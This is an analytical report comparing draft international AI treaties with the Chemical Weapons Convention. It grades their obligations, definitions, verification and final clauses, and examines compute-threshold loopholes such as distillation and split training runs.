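# Draft international AI agreements: how complete they are and how quickly they go out of date

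## What would a draft AI agreement need before governments could sign it?

An international AI agreement would be a treaty in which governments accept limits on how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, develop artificial intelligence. Researchers and campaigners have published several texts for governments to negotiate from. A draft agreement is written in treaty form but not yet adopted by any government, while an outline only describes what a treaty should do. The most detailed draft agreement appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. This "MIRI draft" has fifteen articles and would create a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent artificial superintelligence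 (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign soon, but they argue that if world leaders become alarmed about AI, they will need measures that are ready to negotiate and can be adopted quickly. So it matters how much lawyers and engineers would still have to write then. The easiest way to find out is to look at what negotiators had to put in a treaty that is already in force.

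### What a finished treaty contains

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and requires its members to destroy any they have. Governments began signing it in January 1993, it entered into force in April 1997, and 193 states now belong to it. It is a useful comparison for AI because its negotiators faced roughly the same problem that AI chips pose. Many of the chemicals that go into weapons also go into ordinary products, so the negotiators had to let factories keep using them and give inspectors a way to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

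The official edition of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that the treaty created, runs to 167 pages. The preamble and all 24 articles fill the first 45. Nearly all the rest is annexes, technical attachments that are an integral part of the treaty. The annex on chemicals takes up nine pages and the one on confidentiality seven. The verification annex, which explains how to carry out inspections, takes up 103 pages, more than 60% of the document.

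*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides AI agreements into rules, an institutional structure and technical mechanisms. A finer division makes it easier to see what a draft is missing.

| Part | What it does | Where the Convention has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obligations | Commits each state to do, or not do, certain things | Article I (1 page), plus duties in Articles IV, V and VII |
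| Definitions | Fixes what the obligations cover | Article II (4 pages) |
| Verification | Lets states check on each other | Articles III and IX (8 pages), Verification Annex (103 pages) |
| Institutions | Sets up the bodies that run the treaty | Article VIII (10 pages) |
| Enforcement | Provides for violations | Article XII (under 1 page) |
| Annexes | Hold lists, numbers and procedures | Three annexes (119 pages) |
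| Final clauses | Govern signature, ratification, entry into force, reservations, amendment, withdrawal and official languages | Articles XV, XVI and XVIII to XXIV (5 pages) |

A treaty's basic obligations can take up little of its text. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention has five short paragraphs, and the central one is a promise never to make, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons or to help anyone else do so.

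Definitions take more work. Under Article II, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. This covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Inspectors also need numbers, so the article excludes plants that can make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals from its definition of a weapons production facility. A plant's capacity is the output demonstrated in test runs or, if that is unavailable, the theoretical design figure. Without that rule, an owner and an inspector could calculate different capacities for the same plant.

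Verification begins with declarations, which each state must submit within 30 days of joining. Undeclared sites are the hardest case, so the Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection at any location in another member's territory. The OPCW's Director-General checks that the request is in order and gives the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council, the treaty's governing board, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes a three-quarter majority of all its members, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Afterwards, the Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accused state broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

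On its own, that procedure would be easy to obstruct, so the Verification Annex also sets rules for the inspectors' points of entry, their aircraft, the equipment they may bring, the handling of samples and the monitoring of vehicles leaving the site. Without these rules, a government could stall for weeks by arguing about details such as whether the inspectors' plane may land. The Confidentiality Annex protects the government being inspected. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and sensitive plans and photographs can stay locked up at the inspected facility. An AI agreement would need similar protections, since Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the risks of their own proposal.

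The negotiators drafted the institutions in just as much detail. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) dates from August, five months before the convention was signed. It divides 41 Executive Council seats among the world's regions and reserves 16 of them, as a rule, for the states with the most significant chemical industries. Decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all members. If members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, it is treated as one.

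The treaty's enforcement provisions are thin by comparison. Under Article XII, the conference of member states can do little more than suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures and take grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. An AI draft should at least specify who decides how to respond to a violation and what they may do, but it would be unfair to fault it for not guaranteeing punishment when this treaty doesn't either.

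The final clauses set out when the treaty takes effect and how a state can withdraw. The Convention entered into force 180 days after the 65th ratification. A member can withdraw on 90 days' notice if it states which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. No state may attach reservations to the articles, and the text is equally authentic in six languages.

The 1992 draft already had all 24 articles and all three annexes, and the annexes alone ran to more than 120 pages. The negotiators did this technical work before the treaty was signed, instead of starting with a signed statement of principles. They did leave some work for later. The same document has about 80 more pages on a commission to prepare for the treaty to take effect. The finished Convention also leaves the classification system for confidential documents to the member states' conference, but it specifies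 what the system must achieve and who has to approve it.

Not every arms-control treaty is structured this way. Scher and colleagues leave much of their detail to annexes to be finalised later, and they cite the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as an analogy. Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked out inspection details with each country separately. This is a fair argument for keeping the details out of the treaty itself, but a weaker one for postponing them, because the IAEA's statute dates from 1956 and an inspection agency therefore already existed when the NPT entered into force in 1970. The MIRI draft would have to create its own, the Coalition Technical Body.

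### How developers make a large AI model, and why drafters count compute

A large AI model consists mainly of parameters, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Computers set these numbers during a training run by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the parameters to reduce the error. For the largest models, this takes thousands of AI chips working together in a data centre. AI chips are specialised processors that do a great deal of arithmetic in parallel.

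Pre-training, the first big training run, uses very large datasets and gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is any further training. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. During inference, when somebody uses the finished model, the chips calculate an output without changing the parameters. The same chips can do training and inference, which is a large part of why inspecting them is hard.

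"Compute" usually means the amount of calculation involved. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as one addition or multiplication. A training run's total is measured in FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Chips can also calculate with numbers of different precision, and low-precision steps are faster. The MIRI draft therefore counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't reduce the total by switching formats.

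Drafters measure chip capacity in H100-equivalents, named after NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. The MIRI draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format. Koopmanschap and Barten write that a data centre drawing 10 megawatts holds roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. Scher and colleagues calculate this for 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in an 8-bit format, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit one. Together the chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, two years to reach 10²⁴ and two centuries to reach 10²⁶. The largest training runs likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence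 review advised by over 100 independent experts, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

This arithmetic is the main attraction of compute for treaty drafters. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run before starting it, and an inspector who knows which chips are on site can check whether the estimate is plausible. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but settled on compute as an available proxy because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. In a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, the safety report also describes how models acquire new capabilities as "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

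If governments tested each model after training and banned the dangerous ones, the agreement would have to control everyone who might run those models, because they would already exist. That means policing inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive.

Unlike algorithms, compute also depends on a physical supply chain, which is narrow enough for a coalition to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and that only the Dutch firm ASML builds extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a descriptive one. The MIRI draft's precedent is the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

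Compute is still only a proxy for capability. Better methods get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, so models can improve while staying under a fixed compute threshold (a number of FLOP above which a training run must be reported, supervised or stopped). Developers can also improve a model without a bigger pre-training run. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes a shift towards gains from post-training, and Computer Weekly mentions gains from spending more compute at inference. How quickly these gains make a threshold less effective has to be measured. There is still a case for counting compute, because no one has offered a capability measure that works before training, but any number written into a treaty will need updating.

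### Grading a draft

A draft can be excellent on definitions and have nothing on withdrawal, so it makes more sense to grade each part than the whole. Four steps are enough:

1. Absent: the text has no provision on the subject.
2. Principle only: states accept an aim, but nobody gets a procedure for reaching it. In the MIRI draft, parties make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of AI chips.
3. Mechanism drafted: the text assigns tasks to particular people or bodies, but something they need is still unwritten. The MIRI draft requires states to report larger training runs in advance, and inspectors must approve them in writing at the site. How the Coalition Technical Body would then monitor the run is left to a future annex.
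4. Usable without further drafting: officials could carry out the provision as it stands. The Convention's challenge inspection passes, and so does the MIRI draft's definition of an H100-equivalent, which an engineer could apply to a chip's data sheet this afternoon.

People will disagree most about the line between steps 3 and 4. A reasonable test is whether two governments that distrust each other would read the clause and do the same thing. A clause can delegate a decision and still meet step 4 if the text specifies who decides and how.

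A provision can be complete and still stop fitting the technology. The text of the Chemical Weapons Convention was complete in 1993, but its members had to change its list of the most dangerous chemicals, with effect from June 2020. The definition of a chemical weapon did not have to change, because it depends on what a chemical is intended for, and the treaty states explicitly that the lists do not define the term.

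This trade-off is awkward for AI drafts. The MIRI draft's opening article forbids developing ASI "by any means". New methods won't make that ban obsolete, but an inspector can't measure compliance with it. An inspector can check a training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but that kind of clause goes out of date. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at that ceiling to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time an agreement takes effect. A part that scores 4 for completeness can therefore still be a poor fit for the AI of its day, and a part that scores 2 may never go out of date.

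Political support is a separate matter that the scale does not count. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and better annexes would not create it.

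## Which draft texts exist, and how much of a treaty does each contain?

Treaty texts on advanced AI began to appear in 2023. By the end of 2025, at least three drafts were available: a treaty for a global compute cap, the companion treaty to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the MIRI draft. Some other proposals with "treaty" in their names are only outlines. Governments have concluded their own AI treaty through the Council of Europe, but it deals with human rights and does not limit how capable AI may become.

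### The texts of 2023

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation came first. It was written by Tolga Bilge, who later co-wrote the policy plan *A Narrow Path*. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the treaty sets two compute thresholds. Only an international institution, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory, may develop models between the two thresholds, and nobody may develop models above the higher one. The laboratory would also work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intended. The treaty also includes an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

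The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* contains much the same requests but no treaty text. Its signatories want compute thresholds that fall as algorithms improve, a joint safety laboratory modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, wide access to models that stay within safe limits, and a commission to monitor compliance.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) draws on Bilge's proposal, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti, of the AI company Conjecture, published the text in November 2023 and revised it in September 2025. It has 14 articles and is open to all states. Each member would ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. Members would also regulate systems above a lower "Danger Threshold". A separate clause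 bans human-level AI and ASI regardless of how much compute was used to train them.

The words "possession and use" make this text much stricter than it first looks. According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Read literally, Miotti's treaty would require members to stop using all of them. The MIRI draft has the same ceiling but applies it only to new training. Scher and colleagues point out that many of the older models have been openly released, so no government could prevent people from running them.

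Miotti's final clauses are the most complete of any AI draft discussed here. The treaty takes effect 60 days after the second ratification. The UN Secretary-General keeps the official documents, a member can leave on six months' notice, and the text is equally authentic in the UN's six official languages. The threshold of two ratifications looks like a mistake, because any two countries could bring the treaty into force, even if neither has any AI developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention required 65 ratifications.

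The middle of the treaty is less detailed. Members report where their large concentrations of AI hardware are, but they only promise to negotiate a protocol for outside inspectors and the creation of an international agency to verify compliance. The phrase "good faith" appears in five of the fourteen articles, mostly where the treaty should specify a procedure.

This affects the compute cap because Article VI leaves adjusting the thresholds to the agency, which would not exist when the treaty took effect. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year, but only to review the thresholds and discuss changes. The treaty also has no article on amendments. On a strict reading, the starting thresholds would therefore stay fixed until members negotiated a second agreement to create the agency.

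Enforcement is also weak. Members report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, and settle their disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. So a government could use the beginning and end of this text but would need to write most of the middle.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Existential Risk Observatory, compared proposals for international AI agreements published since 2023. Most proposals use training compute as a first filter for deciding which models need oversight, with suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

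The proposers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof for models above the threshold. Some would require the developer to prove that a model is safe, as in other high-risk industries. They concede that nobody can yet explain how a large model reaches its conclusions, so in practice the proof would have to be a broader risk assessment. Luca Righetti instead assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and suggests designing tests that would settle the question, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create bioweapons. The choice matters a lot for a treaty because it determines which side prevails when the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with today's tests.

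They also disagree about the legal form. Robert Trager and colleagues propose an organisation that certifies whether states meet international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, which would give outsiders a commercial reason to comply. Other researchers think no new treaty or institution is feasible in the near future, and would rather strengthen the existing collection of UN bodies, summits and standards organisations. Scholefield and colleagues prefer a treaty because they think the risks are severe and cross borders.

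Their own proposal, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, is an outline. Barten (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out*, calls it the "contours of a possible treaty", which is a fair description. The recommendations come to five:

- a compute threshold above which states regulate development
- audits of the models themselves
- audits of developers' security and risk management
- reporting duties for cloud companies, including checks on who their customers are
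- verification through the chip supply chain, with inspections

It is "conditional" because development may continue unless AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, find a model's risk unacceptable. Member states must then make sure the developer pauses. Unlike Bilge, Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from the rules.

The proposal leaves the threshold for the safety institutes to set, and has no definitions, voting rules or withdrawal clause. A competent legal team could write those, but the dependence on safety institutes is harder to fix. The treaty needs both the United States and China, but in early 2025 China had no official national institute, only five institutions that together did similar work. For models from other countries, institutes may also be unable to run the tests that need the deepest access, so they would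 have to accept one another's results. The United States would then rely on a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe to continue training, and China would rely on American findings about American models. The UK's institute has also said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

The outline has a practical advantage over a ban, because a government can start on parts of it by itself. Scholefield and colleagues argue that countries could already require security audits and customer checks at home. They also want companies to report incidents of harm, partly because they suspect that public support will come only after something has gone wrong.

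### The companion treaty

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that ASI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Its companion treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website If Anyone Builds It. The treaty's drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and call many of their numbers guesses.

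Each member would promise not to develop or deploy ASI by any means, to prevent anyone under its jurisdiction from doing so, and to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop non-members. Only members could own AI chips that might lead to ASI without supervision. The MIRI draft contains the same promises in nearly the same words.

The two treaties differ most in who runs them. The companion treaty creates an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the OPCW. Every member has one vote in a conference that sets policy and adopts the budget. A 15-seat Executive Council has five places for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states elected from across the world's regions. A technical secretariat does the daily work. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Other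 countries may attend review conferences and recommend amendments, but they get no vote.

Choosing between these texts means choosing between two routes to an agreement. The companion treaty assumes that most of the world negotiates together, as it did on chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues assume that the United States and China make a deal first and then bring in everyone else. The second route seems quicker to negotiate, but nearly 200 other governments would have to accept rules that the United States and China can rewrite.

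### The MIRI draft, article by article

According to MIRI's *Summary*, the full report is over fifty pages long, including appendices. Each article comes with notes on the drafters' reasoning and on earlier treaties with similar provisions, so the agreement itself is much shorter than the report.

| Article | What it does | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I. Primary purpose | Bans developing or deploying ASI, and activities that materially advance toward it | Where the point of no return lies |
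| II. Definitions | Defines 20 terms, including the training thresholds | A precise definition of "AI chips" |
| III. The Coalition | Creates the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body | How the council admits new members |
| IV. AI training | Bans the largest training runs and requires approval for medium-sized ones | The list of approved training techniques |
| V. Chip consolidation | Gives states 120 days to move covered chip clusters into declared facilities | How officials certify that chips have been destroyed |
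| VI. Chip production | Puts chip factories under monitoring and controls sales | Which factories count, and how to monitor them |
| VII. Chip use | Requires continuous on-site checks, and switches off chips that nobody can verify | Which checks to use |
| VIII. Restricted research | Restricts work that brings ASI closer or undermines verification | Which research is prohibited and which only monitored |
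| IX. Research verification | Requires a domestic agency in each state and allows interviews with researchers | The size of penalties |
| X. Information and inspections | Protects whistleblowers and permits up to 20 challenge inspections per country per year | The lists of approved inspectors |
| XI. Disputes | Gives a state five days to answer a complaint | A deadline for the council's ruling |
| XII. Protective actions | Permits sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force against ASI projects | What counts as credible evidence |
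| XIII. Technical reviews | Lets the Coalition Technical Body test new models to see whether the limits still work | The tests |
| XIV. Revision | Lets the council amend the agreement, with a review conference every three years | How the conference reaches decisions |
| XV. Withdrawal | Requires 12 months' notice and the removal or disabling of covered chip clusters | How to certify that a departing state cannot build dangerous AI |

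Articles IV to VII work together as the core of the draft. Inspectors can approve a training run only if they can reach the chips, so states have to declare their clusters. Declarations achieve little if factories keep supplying chips to undeclared sites, so Article VI provides for tracking chips from fabrication to installation. Article VII addresses the case where the operator of a declared facility claims to be running an old model while training a new one.

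Articles VIII and IX deal with restricting research, because a compute limit doesn't stop algorithms from improving. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and that it's normally a bad idea, but they argue that better algorithms would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous too. Neither Miotti's treaty nor the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a comparable ban on research.

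Seven bracketed notes in the draft, in Articles II and IV to VII, mark where an annex would need to supply definitions, lists or procedures, but no annex exists yet. Some gaps in the table are deliberate, since Scher and colleagues want the Coalition Technical Body to choose and update verification methods as the technology changes. A finished treaty would still need an initial set of methods, because Article VII requires chips to be powered off wherever verification is inadequate. Without agreed methods, two governments could reasonably disagree about whether a large share of the world's AI chips should be running.

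More surprisingly, no article covers signature, ratification, entry into force, reservations or official languages, even though other articles depend on them. The 120 days for consolidating chips run from the date of entry into force, which no clause defines. Any further training of a model made before that date counts as post-training, which has a lower ceiling.

The draft also doesn't say how a country applies to join or whether existing members could refuse it. This omission matters because non-members may not own or operate the chips that the agreement supervises, and the Coalition Technical Body would presume against selling them any.

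These omissions would probably take a few days to fix. Miotti covers most of what is missing in two short articles, and the negotiators could copy the rest from almost any modern treaty. The annexes need more than drafting, because somebody has to work out the procedures first.

Scher and colleagues expect an actual deal to spread its contents across several agreements, as governments did for nuclear weapons with the IAEA's statute, the NPT and the START treaties, which cut American and Soviet arsenals. An AI coalition could likewise set up its technical body first. Putting the training limits and the chip register in separate agreements would be riskier, because inspectors need the register to enforce the limits.

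The drafts also contain little about how the restrictions would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys existing agreements and finds it unclear which conditions should decide when limits on AI are relaxed. Miotti's draft has one sentence on this, which allows the ceiling to be removed if the agency has "compelling evidence" that it can build human-level AI and ASI safely. The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, and its articles set no conditions for lifting the ban. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including an alignment research field with a record of solving problems over several years. They would need to move at least some of these into the agreement, because a state asked to give up a technology for decades will want to know what would end the ban.

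### What governments have on the table

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the signatories, according to *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty*.

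Parties to the convention commit to keeping their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. It therefore sets no limit on the size of model a company can train. The convention is good evidence that governments can agree on a legal text about AI, but weak evidence that they would agree to stop building something.

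"Framework convention" is a loose term for a treaty that starts with broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements, usually called protocols. The UN's climate convention works this way. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, applies the model to advanced AI. It aims to spread the benefits of AI, address global risks and make decisions that countries regard as legitimate. Scholefield and colleagues count nine possible protocols in it. The proposal also includes an international laboratory for models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and a ban on models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist.

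A framework convention lets states join before they agree on anything difficult, which makes it attractive but is a flaw if the aim is to stop a dangerous training run in the next few years. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who favour framework conventions, recognise the danger of a text that is too broad. They recommend listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, and specifying the verification arrangements in the convention itself. A framework that followed their advice would look more like the Chemical Weapons Convention.

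Governments took up the subject again in September 2026, when Singapore raised the idea of a UN framework convention and more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. The United States and China also have a dialogue on AI. Declarations normally create no legal duties, and someone would still have to draft the convention.

MIRI outlines how this kind of diplomacy could lead to its own draft agreement. The United States and China would begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking its own chips. They would then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate verifiable limits and test ways of checking them, with other countries joining later. A treaty text would come long after the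 first bilateral talks, but the drafts would be most useful if officials read them early, because the verification methods need years of work.

### The drafts compared

In the table below, "yes" means that a text has its own provision on the subject, even one with little detail. A promise to negotiate something later counts as "no", so the compute cap treaty has a "no" for inspections and for a new agency. The table omits the companion treaty, which is closely related to the MIRI draft. The entries for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty refer to its list of recommendations.

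| Part of a treaty | Compute cap treaty (2023) | Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2025) | MIRI draft (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central obligations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Definitions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reporting of chips or computing use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections | No | Yes | Yes |
| New agency to run the treaty | No | No | Yes |
| Regular conference of members | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dispute settlement | Yes | No | Yes |
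| Measures against a state that breaks the rules | No | No | Yes |
| Written annexes | No | No | No |
| Signature, ratification and entry into force | Yes | No | No |
| Reservations | No | No | No |
| Amendment | No | No | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Official languages | Yes | No | No |

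## Do the drafts say clearly what is forbidden?

The 20 definitions in Article II of the MIRI draft largely determine what an inspector may stop. MIRI's *Article II* has a similar list of 16 for the companion treaty, with nearly the same wording for the central terms. Some of these definitions are precise enough that they would hold up against a hostile lawyer. Others depend on vague words such as "significantly", or on an annex that doesn't exist.

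### AI and superintelligence

Both texts define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. This definition covers satnavs and chess programs, but its breadth causes less trouble than it might seem to, because the obligations apply to training runs, chips and research, which are defined separately, rather than to AI as such.

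Scher and colleagues have a reason to want broad limits on research, because machine learning may not remain the only route to ASI. In their notes on these limits, they mention brain-inspired systems, genetic algorithms and the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI research, and they expect such methods to need far less compute. They concede that the limits may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", but hope they will hardly affect other fields.

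The training limits are narrower than the definition of AI, though. A training run is defined as a process that optimises an AI's parameters, and parameters are defined in terms of neural networks. A very capable symbolic program would therefore count as AI but have no training run. Only the general ban on ASI and the research rules would apply to it, not the compute limits in Article IV.

ASI is any AI with such superhuman abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is based on the harm that states want to avoid, and a developer can't escape it by showing that its system is mediocre at some task. But nobody can test whether an AI meets the definition, because the answer depends on humanity's defences as well as on the AI, and the only conclusive demonstration would be the destruction of humanity.

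The drafters get around this with a presumption that any developer who breaks the limits in Article IV without authorisation was trying to create ASI. In practice, then, enforcement depends on the FLOP count, and nobody has to prove what the developer intended.

The definition doesn't say whether the accused can rebut the presumption. The European Union's AI Act has a milder version, which presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may contest the resulting classification, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The consequences are more serious under the MIRI draft, because Article XII lets states act against projects aimed at ASI, with military force as a last resort.

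If a company exceeds the limit by 2% because of a counting error, Article IV requires the state to report and halt the run, and the Coalition Technical Body may let it resume. But under Article II, the same run is an attempt to build ASI. Article XII requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, so nobody could lawfully bomb a data centre over this error. The draft would still be better with a sentence letting the state show what the run was for.

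### Operations, chips and clusters

The FLOP rule takes the higher of the raw count and its 16-bit equivalent, so a run of 10²² operations in an 8-bit format counts in full. A 32-bit operation presumably counts double, but the definition has no conversion table.

It also doesn't specify which operations count as part of a run. Large runs crash and restart, engineers recompute some results to save memory, and there are usually smaller trial runs beforehand. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that FLOP accounting still has ambiguities and needs more work. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose seven principles for an accounting standard that is hard to game, is consistent across countries and doesn't discourage developers from reducing risks. A rule that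 counted safety tests towards the limit, for example, would reward companies for testing less. Negotiators could start from the annex on training compute in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the AI Act.

AI chips are harder to define. The drafts describe them as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI, then add that the term "may also include" other hardware that somebody could repurpose. This leaves unclear whether a gaming graphics card counts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they rely on total computing capacity instead. That helps with clusters but not with sales, because an exporter has to know which kind of chip it is selling. The MIRI draft presumes against any sale of AI chips to non-members, while other advanced chips need only authorisation and tracking.

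A covered chip cluster is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on a job. Engineers can check most of this. One example in the companion treaty is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. The example doesn't require the servers to have one owner, so three university departments with one such server each could have a cluster to declare and not know it.

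The wording has two slips. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes 17 H100s in 17 different cities. The drafters can't have meant this, because Article V lets small unconnected stocks stay where they are. Article V also covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and exempts those below 16, but has no rule for exactly 16. H100 servers often hold eight chips, so a cluster of two such servers would fall under neither rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) has since added a limit on total chip memory, because an evader could otherwise spread training across many small groups of chips.

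### Four ordinary projects

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to make an old model better at programming. Generating the model's many attempted solutions takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and updating its parameters takes another 5 × 10²². The run breaks the 10²³ FLOP ceiling on post-training if both count, but is legal with approval if only the updates count. Counting both is the better reading, because the definition of a training run mentions reinforcement learning and covers the whole "computational process".

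A developer could still generate the attempts separately, store them and call them data. The European guidelines close this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference during training from inference at deployment, and the MIRI draft's counting rule could do the same.

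The answer matters because a small amount of this training can improve a model a lot. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1. The later model had a small amount of extra training and used more computing per answer. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

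A company might also train a small new model on a larger one's outputs, which is called distillation. The MIRI draft counts only the compute used to train the small model. If that is below 10²² FLOP, the company needs no permission, even if the larger model is a frontier model from before the agreement, which people may keep using. The European rules also count the larger model's compute, as Technology's Legal Edge explains. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that reusing an existing model can cut the compute for a comparable new one by a factor of up to about ten, and recommends that thresholds take this into account.

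Distillation also exposes a gap in the definition of post-training. The post-training limit is ten times as high for a new model as for one that predates the agreement. If the company starts from a cut-down copy of the old model, Article II has no test for whether the result is a new model or a modified old one.

A third developer improves one model through a series of post-training runs. Article IV limits "any post-training run" but has no rule for adding runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP each would total nine times the ceiling. Inspectors could stop that series, because each run needs their approval, but a hundred runs of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each would reach the same total without any report. On Scher and colleagues' figures for chip speed, a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would finish all hundred runs in about 25 hours.

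A sensible tribunal would probably treat the hundred runs as one process, because the drafters say they want to prevent large modifications to old models. But the definition doesn't specify where a process begins and ends. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* recommends counting fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or the aggregate". The MIRI draft should also count runs in the aggregate, but it should not adopt the 15% threshold, which for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is 150 times the draft's own ceiling.

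Finally, a hospital consortium needs a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP for a medical model. Article IV lets the Coalition Technical Body authorise exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. The Executive Council can veto these exceptions. The consortium knows whom to ask and that the run would be supervised, but not what it has to prove or how long a decision will take, and it can't appeal. The clause also doesn't specify how to distinguish a medical model from a general one. A system that reads the whole medical literature and talks to patients would need many of the abilities of a general model.

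### Which research may continue?

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute required
- decentralised training methods that would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute thresholds
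- advances in the manufacture of AI-relevant chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

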